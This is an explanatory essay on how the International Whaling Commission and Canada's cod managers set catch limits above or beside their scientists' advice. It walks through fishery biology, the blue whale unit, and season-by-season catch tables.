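# Fisheries and whaling bodies that overrode their own scientific advice

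## How catch limits are set and where scientific advice can be lost

Governments limit how much their fleets may catch at sea, and most ask scientists how high the limit can safely be. A minister or a commission of national delegates then makes the decision. Two bodies are well-known examples of wasted scientific advice. Governments founded the International Whaling Commission under a 1946 convention to conserve whales and keep the whaling industry orderly. Over the next quarter of a century, its members hunted the great whales of the Antarctic until most of the whaling nations had given up the hunt. Canada's Department of Fisheries and Oceans (DFO) managed the northern cod fishery off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, once the largest cod fishery in the world, and closed it in July 1992 after the cod had collapsed.

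In both cases politicians did ignore sound warnings from scientists, as the familiar accounts say, but other things also went wrong. Telling these failures apart takes a little fishery biology.

### Stocks and what they can yield

A catch limit applies to a stock, which the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) defines in its fisheries glossary as a group of animals of one species that occupy a well-defined area independently of other such groups. A stock gains members through recruitment, when young animals grow large enough to catch, and loses them to age, disease and predators. The gain minus the loss is its natural increase. The sustainable yield is a catch equal to that increase, which leaves the stock the same size at the end of the year as at the start.

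The sustainable yield depends on the size of the stock. A stock at its natural maximum has no increase, because births only replace deaths, and a stock near extinction has too few animals to produce many young. The increase is greatest at some size in between, and a catch equal to that increase is the maximum sustainable yield. A badly depleted stock therefore still has a small sustainable yield. Holt's *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* gives an example from 1963, when scientists estimated the sustainable yield of Antarctic fin whales at about 5,000 a year. They estimated that the same stock could yield 20,000 a year after about 11 years without whaling. Catching 5,000 a year would have been sustainable in the strict sense, but it would have kept the stock at its depleted size indefinitely.

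A stock shrinks when the catch is larger than the natural increase. If a stock of 100,000 whales grows by 5% a year and whalers take a fixed 14,000 a year, the stock falls by 9,000 in the first year.

| Year | Whales at the start | Natural increase | Catch | Whales at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 14,000 | 91,000 |
| 2 | 91,000 | 4,550 | 14,000 | 81,550 |
| 3 | 81,550 | 4,078 | 14,000 | 71,628 |
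| 6 | 50,269 | 2,513 | 14,000 | 38,783 |
| 9 | 14,058 | 703 | 14,000 | 761 |

The stock falls by 9,000 whales in the first year and by more than 13,000 in the ninth, even though the catch stays the same. The losses grow because a smaller stock adds fewer whales each year. After t years the number left is 280,000 − 180,000 × 1.05^t, which reaches zero soon after the ninth year.

Under the same formula, a compromise that halved the catch to 7,000 would still wipe out the stock, in about 26 years instead of nine. Any whaling company would see even that cut as a heavy sacrifice. Delay would also make the required cut larger: limiting the catch to 5,000 would hold the stock steady in the first year, but three years later the limit would have to be about 3,600.

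Real stocks decline less predictably. Their percentage growth usually rises as their numbers fall, because the survivors have more food, and fleets can't keep catching animals at the same rate when only a few hundred are left. Catches tend to fall below the limit before the stock is gone. In the 1962/63 season, the Antarctic limit was 15,000 blue whale units, but the fleets took only 11,306. One unit equalled one blue whale or two fin whales.

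A fixed number is therefore a risky limit, and managers can set a rate of fishing instead. Fishing mortality (F) is the continuous rate at which fishing removes fish over the year. At F = 0.20, fishing removes 1 − e^(−0.20), or about 18%, of the fish by the end of the year if none die from other causes. The share is below 20% because the rate applies only to the fish that remain, and their number falls as the year goes on.

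Canada's target fishing rate for cod was called F0.1. To find it, scientists plot the expected yield from each young fish that joins the stock against the fishing rate, F. The curve rises steeply at first, then flattens and eventually falls. F0.1 is the rate at which the curve's slope is a tenth of its slope at zero fishing, so a small increase in fishing adds only a tenth as much yield as the same increase would from zero. Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich put F0.1 for northern cod at 0.20 in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?*, their attack on DFO's handling of its scientists.

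Scientists turn the rate into a catch limit, which fisheries call the total allowable catch or TAC, by applying the percentage to their estimate of the stock. (Strictly, a quota is one country's or one boat's share of the TAC.) An estimate of a million tonnes gives a limit of 180,000 tonnes. If the stock is actually half a million tonnes, catching 180,000 tonnes removes 36% of it, and F is about 0.45, more than double the target. When the stock shrinks, a limit of this type falls only if the estimate falls too.

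### From data to catch

Managing a fishery or a whale hunt involves five stages: data, assessment, advice, decision and catch. The data include records of past catches, the ages of sampled animals, hauls by research vessels and, very often, the catch rate, which is the catch per hour of trawling or per day of hunting. Catch rates cost little to collect because the boats produce them anyway. But skippers go where the fish are, so catch rates can stay high while the stock declines. Hutchings and colleagues report that in the mid-1980s, trawlers' catch rates suggested that the northern cod stock was growing, while research surveys suggested it was shrinking.

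Scientists feed such data into a model to estimate the stock's size and the fishing mortality rate, F. They then use the estimates to recommend a limit, or to present a few options with their consequences. ICES, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises European governments, describes a typical procedure. Its staff first agree on the question with the government. Researchers then analyse the data, scientists with no stake in the matter review the analysis, and a committee that includes an appointee of each member government agrees on the text. The scientists' work ends there. In Canada, scientific advice went next to a committee of industry and government representatives and then to the minister. At the whaling commission, it went to the national delegates, who needed a three-quarters majority to change a limit, and any government could exempt itself from the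 result by objecting in time.

Researchers who study many fisheries at once try to examine these stages separately. In *The necessity for response indicators in fisheries management*, Piet, van Overzee and Pastoors (2010) examined 125 stocks on which ICES had given advice between 1987 and 2006. They assessed how closely the official TAC matched the advice separately from compliance with the TAC. In *Management Effectiveness of the World's Marine Fisheries*, Mora, Myers and colleagues (2009) found that management worldwide fell far short of international standards and identified the conversion of scientific advice into policy as a promising place to improve it.

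### Four ways to lose the advice

Advice can fail to protect a stock because the assessment is wrong, because the scientists soften the advice before they give it, because the decision-makers override it, or because the fleet breaks the limit. All four happened in both whaling and the northern cod fishery, though the documents prove some better than others.

The least familiar part of both the cod and whaling cases is that the scientists' own assessments were wrong. CAFSAC, a committee of DFO scientists, gave the official advice on cod until 1993. In 1986 it reviewed its own work and concluded that it had overestimated the stock every year since 1977. Meeting the F0.1 target would have required catches 30 to 70% lower than it had advised, and the fleet had been fishing at about twice the intended rate. This could happen without any minister rejecting the advice. On whaling, Holt calls the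 scientists' advice "highly over-optimistic" in retrospect, since the blue, fin and sei whales had declined much further than anyone imagined at the time. This judgment carries some weight because it covers the work of the outside scientists whom the commission appointed to assess the stocks in the early 1960s, and Holt was one of them.

Advice is harder to trace when scientists soften it themselves, but the whaling commission's scientists recorded doing so. In 1954 their sub-committee thought a catch of about 11,000 to 12,000 units might be sustainable, but recommended 14,500 for the 1955/56 season because its members expected the commission to reject so large a cut. The commission set the limit at 15,000. This was only 500 units above the official advice but 3,000 to 4,000 above what the scientists thought might be sustainable, so comparing the limit with the official advice alone misses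 most of the excess.

The cod case is a similar but weaker example of softening. In 1990 CAFSAC calculated three catch options for 1991: 100,000, 150,000 and 170,000 tonnes. The lowest matched the F0.1 target, but CAFSAC advised that catches did not need to come down to the target that year, and the committee of industry and government representatives never considered that option. Hutchings and colleagues show that the scientists' own advice removed the cautious option from consideration. They do not show that the scientists held back for fear of rejection, so softening is an inference here.

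An override is a decision to set a limit different from the one the body's own scientists advised. For 1991 the minister chose 190,000 tonnes, more than the highest of CAFSAC's three options, which already corresponded to double the target rate. The whaling commission's clearest override came in 1963. Its scientists had estimated the sustainable yield of fin whales at the equivalent of 2,500 units, and the commission had a proposal for 4,000 before it, but it set the limit at 10,000. That limit also covered sei whales, for which the scientists had no estimate, but no plausible allowance for sei whales would account for the difference. A body can also override its scientists by setting a limit lower than they thought necessary. In either case, the scientists must have advised a specific figure for there to be an override. In 1957 most of the commission's scientists called the catch dangerously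 high but did not name a better figure, so nobody can say how far the limit was from their advice.

Whaling crews from several countries also cheated, faking the lengths of undersized whales so routinely that scientists called the results "stretched whales", and the Soviet Union altered the catch statistics it submitted. There is less evidence of cheating in the cod fishery. Boats discard unwanted fish, mostly dead, which reduces the stock without appearing in the landings. CAFSAC asked in 1986 for discards to be measured, but DFO had still not fully documented them by 1995, so catches may have exceeded the limit by an unknown amount. Even when catches stay within a limit, the limit may not have restrained fishing. Piet and colleagues doubt whether compliance is the right measure for European stocks, because the TAC often seems not to have constrained the fleet. The same was true of the whaling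 limit of 15,000 units when whalers failed to reach it.

These four problems need different remedies. Scientists not chosen by the whaling governments might have stated the lower figure in 1954, and foreign inspectors on the factory ships might have stopped crews from exaggerating the lengths of whales. Neither measure would have corrected an overestimate of the cod stock.

### Expert agreement and government decisions

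Haas (1992) set out an influential political science account of how experts sway governments in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*. It defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. In this account, governments facing a technical problem they do not understand turn to these experts, adopt their reading of it, and may come to see their own interests differently. The experts' influence becomes permanent as they take up posts in ministries and secretariats.

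Whaling and cod meet most of the conditions under which, according to later studies of this theory, experts are likely to persuade decision-makers. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, collected these conditions, which include uncertainty, access to decision-makers, respected quantitative data, and a problem in nature rather than in society. Yet Peterson (1992), in *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling*, a study from Haas's own special issue, found that whale scientists shaped particular decisions only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Before that, industry managers had more influence, and afterwards environmentalists did. Peterson does credit the scientists with ruling out the most extreme options on either side.

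The theory can be defended in two ways. Haas acknowledged from the start that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve. Cross adds that a community persuades better when it is cohesive, and the whaling scientists were divided, with a Dutch member disputing the decline of the fin whale for years. Cross's point does not help with cod. CAFSAC presented a united view, as its procedures required, but its estimates of the stock's size were wrong for years, and the theory barely addresses whether experts deserve their influence.

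### What the evidence can show

Minutes, reports and memoranda are the best evidence of who advised what and when, and without them nobody could tell whether advice was softened or overridden. They contain much less evidence of motive and don't cover some of the important discussions. The whaling commission barred the press from quoting its verbatim records in 1958, and governments bargained over national shares in private, so Holt admits that any account of those talks is partly speculative. In Canada, the detailed reports of CAFSAC's subcommittees were not open to the public. Many of the fullest accounts also come from people who took sides in the dispute. Interviews with the scientists can supply motives missing from the files, but they rely on memory and self-justification.

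Scientists assess whether the advice was right through later reconstructions, running the old catches through better models to estimate how many animals there were. False catch records can make these estimates wrong. The estimates also reflect what scientists know today, so they don't show what a committee could have known when it met.

Economic models are less direct evidence. In the 1970s, the mathematician Colin Clark showed that running down slow-growing whale stocks would have been profitable, but this does not prove that any company or government reasoned that way. Counts across many fisheries show how often TACs exceed the advice, and so whether the two famous cases are unusual. But because these counts use the advice as the standard, a cod limit that matched CAFSAC's inflated figures would count as a success. Comparisons between fisheries with and without binding rules come closest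 to testing a remedy. However, governments choose their own rules, and those that adopted binding ones may already have been more willing to restrain their fleets.

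## The whaling commission's records, 1946 to 1971

The whaling commission published a report of every annual meeting and, from 1954, substantial reports from its scientists. With these, a reader can follow, season by season, what the scientists advised, what the delegates voted for and what the fleets then caught, as Holt did in his FAO study. Holt took part in the events as one of the outside scientists known as the Committee of Three, and he drew on his own notes and memories as well as the documents. His account contains errors, such as giving the same catch, 8,429 units, for both 1963/64 and 1964/65. The official table in *International Whaling Statistics LIV* (1965), which the Norwegian Committee for Whaling Statistics compiled from the fleets' returns, has that figure for 1963/64. The table is therefore the safer source for catches, although the Soviet returns behind it were false.

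### What the 1946 convention allowed

Fifteen governments signed the convention in Washington in 1946, and the commission first met in 1949. The rules on seasons, minimum sizes and the catch limit were in a Schedule that the commission could amend by vote. Amendments had to be "based on scientific findings". The same article of the convention required the commission to consider the interests of the whaling industry and its customers, and it did not rank one requirement above the other.

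An amendment needed three-quarters of the votes cast, so four governments out of fifteen could block one. Five countries (Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the Soviet Union) hunted in the Antarctic with factory ships, which processed at sea the whales killed by small, fast catcher boats. Any government could also avoid being bound by an amendment by objecting within 90 days, and its objection gave all the others at least another 90 days to object. The amendment then applied only to governments that had not objected. One objection was likely to bring more, because a government that stayed bound would be restricting its own fleet while a rival carried on. A government could also leave the convention on 30 June of any year if it gave notice by 1 January.

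The commission could not limit the number of factory ships or allot quotas to individual ships or national fleets. The American delegation had insisted on this in 1946, while Britain and Norway had wanted to divide the catch between countries. All the fleets therefore hunted under a single limit, and a company that wanted a bigger share had to kill whales faster. Factory ships sent weekly catch reports to a bureau in Sandefjord, Norway, which forecast the day the total would reach the limit and closed the season then. The number of catcher boats rose from 129 in 1946/47 to 263 in 1951/52, while the season shrank from 121 days to 64. Companies that had paid for the additional boats then needed a high limit to keep them working.

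Scientists had little independence in this system. The Scientific Committee dates from 1951, and the national commissioners chose its members every year. Representatives of the whaling companies either belonged to the national delegations or sat close behind the commissioners. Each factory ship carried inspectors, but the ship's own government appointed and paid them. Norway proposed foreign observers in 1955, but the commission did not arrange for any on the Antarctic ships until the 1972/73 season.

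### Where 16,000 units came from

The commission took its first catch limit, 16,000 blue whale units, from a 1944 conference in London. Whaling companies had devised the unit in the early 1930s, when they were limiting production to support the price of whale oil. They assumed that a blue whale yielded 110 barrels of oil and set the values of other species roughly in proportion. Eventually, one unit equalled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales.

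At the London conference Norway proposed 16,000 units, the United States 15,000 and Britain 20,000. The three senior scientists of the British, Norwegian and American delegations had come up with the figure of 16,000 without an estimate of how many whales there were. They reasoned that it would halve the catch of 1937/38, that the stocks had probably grown during the war, and that such a catch would be sustainable if the season was short. Later research did not confirm the wartime growth. The delegates cared more about establishing a limit than about the number, which they assumed they could change later. The Norwegian delegate afterwards admitted that 16,000 was "just a bit too much".

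The first limit itself came from weak scientific advice. The commission kept it without question until 1953, and every later proposal started from it, so a scientist who thought the limit should be 11,000 units had to argue for a cut of nearly a third.

### How the unit hid the loss of blue whales

A catch limit set in units did not limit the catch of any one species. One blue whale counted as a whole unit, so crews had good reason to take any blue whale they met, however few were left, and to make up the rest of the total with fin whales. *International Whaling Statistics LVII* (Committee for Whaling Statistics, 1966) converts the whole Antarctic catch, including that of the land stations, into units and gives these totals and shares.

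| Season | Total units | Blue whales killed | Fin whales' share of units | Humpbacks' share | Sei whales' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951/52 | 17,103 | 5,130 | 66% | 4% | 1% |
| 1955/56 | 16,259 | 1,614 | 86% | 4% | 1% |
| 1960/61 | 17,261 | 1,744 | 83% | 2% | 5% |
| 1962/63 | 11,306 | 947 | 83% | 1% | 8% |
| 1963/64 | 8,773 | 112 | 82% | 0% | 17% |
| 1964/65 | 7,323 | 20 | 53% | 0% | 46% |

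Between 1951/52 and 1960/61, the total catch rose slightly while the catch of blue whales fell by two-thirds. The blue whale catch had begun falling long before, from 29,410 in the Antarctic in 1930/31, according to the Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics LII* (1964). When fin whales also became scarce, the fleets moved on to sei whales, killing 20,380 in 1964/65, up from 530 in 1951/52. A ban covering most of the Antarctic from 1963 caused part of the final drop in the blue whale catch, but by then the fleets were finding fewer than a thousand a year.

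The scientists saw this happening and repeatedly asked for a separate limit for each species. The commission answered that separate limits were impractical, and in 1963 it still called the unit the only practical method it could administer. It tried some substitutes. From 1949/50 it allowed factory ships to kill 1,250 humpbacks a season, and in the first year they killed 2,117. It also opened the blue whale season later than the fin whale season. When it voted in 1960 to move the opening from 1 to 14 February, the whaling countries objected and the date did not change. The commission dropped the unit from the 1972/73 season.

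### Cautious scientists and a Dutch dissenter

The commission made its first cut in 1953, to 15,500 units, and nobody dissented. Its scientists produced their first substantial report a year later. In it they softened their figure to 14,500 units and held back on other points. Most of them wanted a separate and very low limit for blue whales, but two of the three Norwegian members thought it unworkable, so the report made no recommendation on it. They proposed opening the Sanctuary, a sector of the Pacific closed to factory ships, to spread the hunting. They wanted to close another sector in exchange, but left that out because they expected the commission to refuse.

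Holt concludes that the scientists were playing politics. Holdgate (2007), in a review of Michael Heazle's book *Scientific Uncertainty and the Politics of Whaling* published under the same title, likewise reports that the committee in its early years did not bother to propose quotas it knew were too strict to pass. Holdgate was summarising Heazle's reading of much the same official record, so his account is only partly independent of Holt's.

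The softer advice achieved little. In 1954 the commission recorded that if both fin and blue whales showed clear signs of depletion, it should immediately make "a further and very substantial reduction" in the catch limit. Over the next four years most of its scientists reported such signs, but the limit went down by 1,000 units and then up by 500.

The Dutch scientist E. J. Slijper dissented from the start. In 1954 he said he was not ready to endorse the figure of 14,500 wholeheartedly and wanted more time to study it. In 1956 everyone on the Scientific Committee except Slijper agreed that the fin whale catch urgently needed a substantial cut. He dissented again in 1957, as did Dutch scientists in 1958 and 1959, always arguing that the evidence was too weak to support a recommendation. His views suited the Dutch delegation and its whaling company, but Holt finds only slight circumstantial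 evidence that he was dishonest.

The evidence was in fact poor. Estimates of the decline depended on the whales' ages, which scientists worked out from ridges on the baleen plates, traces of past pregnancies in the ovaries and layers in the wax plugs of the ears. Slijper proposed marking young whales to check these ages. By the mid-1960s scientists had abandoned the first two methods as untrustworthy and had found that they had been misreading the ear plugs, and that fin and blue whales were twice as old as they had thought. Slijper's doubt was reasonable, but according to Holt the correct ages would have weakened his conclusion by making the case for a rapid decline much stronger.

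Catch rates also gave little warning of trouble in the stocks until about 1959. According to the official statistics, a catcher boat killed 1.30 baleen whales per working day in 1948/49, 1.92 in 1955/56 and 1.89 in 1958/59. The boats were becoming more powerful, and in 1956/57 the fleets took 40% of their catch in the newly opened Sanctuary. The rate then fell to 1.42 in 1960/61 and 1.09 a year later, although the average boat had 40% more engine power than in 1955/56.

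The scientists in the majority did not press their case very hard either. In March 1956 P. Ottestad of Norway presented the first serious population model of the fin whale. It rested on a guess that there had originally been 300,000 to 350,000 of them, but it convinced the others present that the stock was falling rather sharply. No Dutch scientist attended. Those present also worked out possible separate limits of 1,500 blue whales, 1,250 humpbacks and 26,000 fin whales. In blue whale units, this came to 1,500 + 500 + 13,000, or 15,000, the same as the limit already in force. The fin whale figure was also higher than the factory ships' catch in either of the previous two seasons. The scientists said that any later cut in the total should fall on the fin whales. But they named no figure in 1957, when four national groups of scientists called the catch dangerously high, or in 1958.

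The objection procedure gave the Dutch position its force, since one country could not block a vote and Slijper's dissent alone could not have stopped a cut. In 1955 the commission voted 11 to 3 for a limit of 15,000 in 1955/56 and 14,500 from 1956/57 onwards. The Netherlands objected to the second step, and seven other governments followed, including Britain, Norway, Japan and even the United States. In 1956 the commission adopted 14,500 for the coming season, together with a standing rule that no season's limit could exceed 15,000. Under that rule, the limit went back to 15,000 whenever a lower one failed.

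### The objections of 1958

At the commission's 1958 meeting, the British commissioner said that the number of factory ships was growing even though most members believed fin whales were declining. Britain suggested that the whaling countries divide the permitted catch among themselves, because the convention barred the commission from doing so. The Netherlands proposed raising the limit to 16,000 blue whale units, with humpbacks counted separately. The commission had no figure from its scientists and kept the limit at 14,500, over Dutch dissent. All five whaling countries, including Britain, then objected, and the limit for 1958/59 became 15,000.

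In November 1958 the five whaling countries met in London and agreed that the Soviet Union would have 20% of the catch and add no more than three factory ships to the one it had. The other four could not agree on how to divide the remaining 80%. On 29 December Norway gave notice that it would leave the commission, and said openly that it would withdraw the notice if the talks led to a satisfactory agreement on shares. The Netherlands gave notice two days later, and Japan followed in February. Further talks in Tokyo and London produced no agreement. Norway and the Netherlands left on 30 June 1959, promising to keep most of the rules and set their own quotas, while Japan withdrew its notice.

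Holt argues that governments had come to negotiate the total catch limit and their national shares together. They decided what quota they wanted and then sought a total large enough to contain it. Norway, with several factory ships, could have met a lower limit by laying some of them up. The Netherlands had only one and needed a quota big enough to make its voyage profitable. The commission's next decision fits this interpretation well. In 1960, at Britain's suggestion, it suspended the limit for two seasons so that the whaling countries could settle their shares first and the total afterwards. The limits these countries set for themselves in 1960/61 add up to 17,780 units. They caught 16,434, the most in any season since the war.

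Five countries signed an agreement on their shares of the catch in June 1962. Norway had already rejoined the commission by then, and the Netherlands had rejoined in May. Companies had also begun to sell factory ships to Japan along with their quotas. After these sales, Japan had 41% of the catch for 1962/63, Norway 28%, the Soviet Union 20%, the Netherlands 6% and Britain 5%.

### The Committee of Three and the 1963 vote

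At the 1960 meeting the commission also made its most explicit promise to follow scientific advice. It agreed to appoint three specialists in population dynamics from countries that had no factory ships in the Antarctic, to ask them for a report on sustainable yields within a year, and to bring the catch limit into line with the scientific findings by 31 July 1964. No government dissented, but Japan supported the plan only in principle, because the three would not have to report through the Scientific Committee. It emerged later that the Japanese delegation was unwilling to commit itself to advice that nobody had yet written. The United States worked hard for the plan behind the scenes because it had been promoting fisheries commissions around the world and feared that the collapse of this one would damage the rest.

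The three were D. G. Chapman of the United States, K. R. Allen of New Zealand and Holt, who was British but worked for FAO. J. A. Gulland, another British scientist on the FAO staff, later joined them. With the commission's own scientists, they put more than a million items of data onto punched cards for computer analysis. The whaling countries did not authorise £8,000 in time for a joint meeting in 1962, which delayed the work by a year. Meanwhile the suspension ran out, the old limit of 15,000 came back automatically for 1962/63, and the fleets fell far short of it.

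The committee's final report reached the commissioners before their meeting in July 1963. The committee concluded that blue whales and humpbacks were in danger of extinction and needed complete protection for many years, and that fin whales could sustain a catch of about 5,000 a year, or 2,500 units. The fleets had killed 18,668 fin whales in the season just ended. If they went on killing more than 5,000 a year, the stock would be close to extinction in 10 to 20 years, depending on the size of the catches.

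The delegates considered limits of 4,000, 10,000 and 12,000 units for 1963/64 and adopted 10,000, which Japan and the Soviet Union had proposed. Holt reports that many commissioners who favoured 4,000 voted for 10,000 because they expected at least three whaling countries to object to the lower figure and so restore the 15,000-unit limit. The vote is therefore poor evidence of what most delegates thought of the science. The new limit was still four times the estimated yield of fin whales, which then made up more than four-fifths of the catch. The commission did ban the killing of humpbacks throughout the southern hemisphere. It also protected blue whales in the Antarctic, except in one sector where Japan wanted to hunt pygmy blue whales.

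Holt helped write the estimate that the commission disregarded, so he has an interest in its being right. But the conclusion that the limit was too high does not depend on his group's figures. Japanese scientists submitted much higher estimates of what the fin whales could yield. The committee rejected those estimates, and pointed out in 1964 that even they were lower than the agreed limit.

The delegates then argued about whether to pay for more research. Some felt strongly that there was no point in continuing research the commission did not use. Others recalled the promise of 1960, which the meeting reaffirmed on a show of hands. The commission approved the extra year, which would cost about £3,000, by six votes to three, with four abstentions. The next season the fleets caught 8,429 units, including 112 blue whales, and most of the factory ships worked almost until the legal closing date.

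### Deadlock, FAO's rebuke and Ruud's resignation

The commission met again in Sandefjord in June 1964, a month before its own deadline. The United States and Australia proposed 4,000 units for 1964/65, 3,000 for the next season and 2,000 for the one after, and argued that this would keep the promise. The four countries still whaling voted against the proposal, which was enough to defeat it. A Norwegian and Icelandic proposal for 6,000 received one vote, so one of its two sponsors can't have supported it. Japan and the Soviet Union proposed 8,500 and also lost. Supporters of the deep cut cited the scientific advice, while opponents cited the convention's clause about the interests of consumers and the industry.

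The unit also made it hard to predict how a catch limit would affect the whales. Delegates asked the two members of the outside committee who were present what each proposal would do to the whales. They said they could not tell, because nobody knew how many of the units would be fin whales and how many sei whales, or how much time the ships would spend hunting sperm whales, which the limit did not cover.

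The commission set no catch limit for 1964/65 and had no older one to fall back on. The four whaling countries agreed to a voluntary limit of 8,000 units, according to the Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics LVI*. Before the meeting ended, the FAO observer delivered the FAO director-general's reply to a request that the organisation take over the whale assessments. The director-general said FAO would not collaborate if the commission used the studies merely to organise "the more efficient destruction of the resource for which it was responsible".

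A special meeting in May 1965 broke the deadlock. The opening proposals for 1965/66 ranged from 3,000 units (United States) to 4,500 (Japan). The Soviet Union suggested 4,000, but Japan would accept the Soviet plan only at 4,500, and the meeting unanimously agreed to that figure. FAO had taken part after all, and a group of its scientists, including Holt, had supplied the assessment.

J. Ruud, the Norwegian professor who chaired the Scientific Committee, resigned before it met in June, saying that he was not prepared to preside over a committee whose advice the commission continually ignored. Nobody else would take the chair, so Chapman reported to the commission as rapporteur. The committee recognised the limit of 4,500 as the first major cut in whaling. It wanted the commission to make a binding commitment to the further reductions it had discussed, or else to set the limit at about 2,500.

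That summer the commission bound itself to a limit of 4,500 units for 1965/66 and to reductions that would bring the total catch for 1967/68 below the combined sustainable yields of fin and sei whales. No government objected to the amended rule, which the US Marine Mammal Commission reprints in its compendium. At the same meeting, the commission protected blue whales throughout the southern hemisphere, and the countries that had objected to earlier protection withdrew their objections.

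### How far the later limits followed the advice

In 1966 the scientists estimated the sustainable yield at 4,500 fin whales (2,250 units) and between 4,500 and 7,500 sei whales (750 to 1,250 units), for a total of 3,000 to 3,500 units. They asked for a limit far enough below 3,000 to let the fin whales begin to recover, and suggested that the commission consider a complete ban on killing them. The commission unanimously chose 3,500, the top of the estimated range. That left no room in the estimated yield for the catches of the land stations, which did not count towards the limit. A few months earlier, a joint working party of the commission and FAO had calculated that if the southern land stations went on catching as before, the factory ships would have to keep to 1,650 units.

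At its next meeting, the commission more or less kept its promise about 1967/68. The estimate was now 3,100 to 3,600 units. Argentina and Mexico proposed a limit of 3,100, Japan and the Soviet Union proposed 3,300, and the commission settled on 3,200. It kept the same limit for 1968/69. The Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics LXIV* describes this as in line with the policy of staying below the sustainable yields, but whether it was depends on which estimate for sei whales is used. The agreed estimate for fin whales was 2,500 units. Adding FAO's estimate for sei whales, about 660, gives a total of about 3,160, slightly below the limit, though FAO's figure left out one sector of the Antarctic. Adding the Japanese estimate, about 940, gives about 3,440, well above the limit.

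After that the scientists divided along national lines, and the commission again set limits above the majority's figures. In 1969 all the scientists except the Japanese put the yield of fin whales at 1,650 units or fewer, while the Japanese put it at 2,450 to 2,800. With 830 units for sei whales, the majority's total was at most 2,480, and the commission set 2,700. In 1970 the majority's total fell to 2,180, but the limit stayed at 2,700. In 1971 the majority's total fell to 1,930. Soviet scientists now suggested that the committee advise a figure between the majority's range and the Japanese range, and the commission set 2,300. The three limits were 9%, 24% and 19% above the majority's figures. They were not strictly overrides, because the divided committee had not given the commission a single figure to reject.

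| Season | Majority scientific figure (units) | Limit | Factory ships' catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955/56 | 11,000–12,000 privately; 14,500 advised | 15,000 | 14,874 |
| 1956/57 | Substantial cut, no agreed total | 14,500 | 14,745 |
| 1957/58 | "Dangerously high", no figure | 14,500 | 14,851 |
| 1958/59 | Too high, no figure | 15,000 | 15,301 |
| 1959/60 | Too high, no figure | 15,000 | 15,512 |
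| 1960/61 | No figure | Suspended | 16,434 |
| 1961/62 | No figure | Suspended | 15,253 |
| 1962/63 | No figure, assessment under way | 15,000 | 11,306 |
| 1963/64 | 2,500 for fin whales, none for sei | 10,000 | 8,429 |
| 1964/65 | 2,500 for fin whales, none for sei | None; 8,000 voluntary | About 7,000 |
| 1965/66 | About 2,500 | 4,500 | 4,089 |
| 1966/67 | 3,000–3,500 | 3,500 | 3,511 |
| 1967/68 | 3,100–3,600 | 3,200 | 2,804 |
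| 1968/69 | About 3,160 | 3,200 | 2,469 |
| 1969/70 | 2,480 at most | 2,700 | 2,477 |
| 1970/71 | 2,180 | 2,700 | 2,470 |
| 1971/72 | 1,930 | 2,300 | About 2,250 |

The catches for 1964/65 and 1971/72 are approximate because they come from adding up national shares.

J. N. Tønnessen and A. O. Johnsen, the historians of modern whaling whom Holt quotes, wrote that the commission never lowered the limit until the fleets had proved unable to fill it. The figures mostly support this. The limit fell ten times from 1953 onwards, counting the voluntary limit of 1964/65, and seven of those cuts followed a season in which the catch was at least 7% short of it. The first of the seven is doubtful support, since the 1952/53 season may have closed early because of a bad forecast. The other three were two small cuts agreed in 1955, when the fleets were still catching about as much as the rules allowed,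 and the 1967 cut, which followed a season in which they filled the limit exactly.

The totals do not show how the fleets differed, however. In 1963/64 Japan and the Soviet Union caught their full quotas and stopped. The first Japanese factory ship finished on 11 March, almost four weeks before the season closed. Norway took only 1,485 of its 2,800 units and the Netherlands 343 of its 600, which accounted for the whole shortfall. The limit was therefore still restricting Japan's catch, even though the total catch fell short of it. Japan's catch fell from 6,150 units in 1962/63 to 4,600 the next year, and then from about 4,160 in 1964/65 to 2,340 in 1965/66, each time because its quota had shrunk. The cut to 4,500 units in 1965 prevented a large catch by fleets that could still have made it.

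The 1969 cut in the catch limit from 3,200 to 2,700 units did not reduce the number that Japan and the Soviet Union were entitled to take. Norway had sent no factory ships south the season before and had left its 23% of the limit unused. The three countries then reduced Norway's share to 9%, which entitled Japan and the Soviet Union to about 2,457 units between them, compared with about 2,450 under the old limit.

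## The whaling commission after 1972

For ten years after the whaling commission gave up the blue whale unit in 1972, it set catch limits much closer to its scientists' advice than it had in the 1950s and 1960s. Then it departed from their advice again, this time to stop whaling that the scientists thought some stocks could sustain.

### Separate limits for each stock

In June 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling, by 53 votes to none with three abstentions. Ten days later the whaling commission, which then had 14 members, rejected the same proposal from the United States by six votes to four, with four abstentions. These figures come from testimony in the US House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982). The Scientific Committee also opposed a blanket ban. It wanted to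 regulate each stock separately, because some were close to extinction while whalers had barely touched others. Gambell, the commission's secretary, later recalled in *Whither Whaling?* (1992) that the commission took the same view.

At its 1972 meeting, the commission adopted several reforms that its scientists had sought for years. It replaced the blue whale unit with limits for each species and agreed to put international observers on the ships. It also set the first limits for southern sperm whales and for southern minke whales, a small species that the fleets had begun hunting as the larger ones ran out.

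Member countries could still get around a limit by objecting to it. In 1973 the commission set a limit of 5,000 southern minke whales for the coming season. Japan and the Soviet Union objected, and their fleets killed more than 7,000. The commission then set the next season's limit at 7,000. In the 1950s it had likewise gone back to 15,000 units whenever the whaling countries objected to a lower limit.

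The United States kept asking for a moratorium, and in 1974 the commission agreed to a compromise, the New Management Procedure, which it first applied in 1975. The procedure compared each stock with the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield, which scientists took to be 60% of the original number for baleen whales. Stocks more than 10% below that size, or under 54% of their original number, became "protection stocks" with a catch limit of zero. Stocks between 54% and 72% were "sustained management stocks", from which whalers could take at most 90% of the maximum sustainable yield. That allowance shrank by a tenth for every 1% that a stock was below the 60% mark. Stocks above 72% were "initial management stocks", which whalers could reduce towards the 60% mark.

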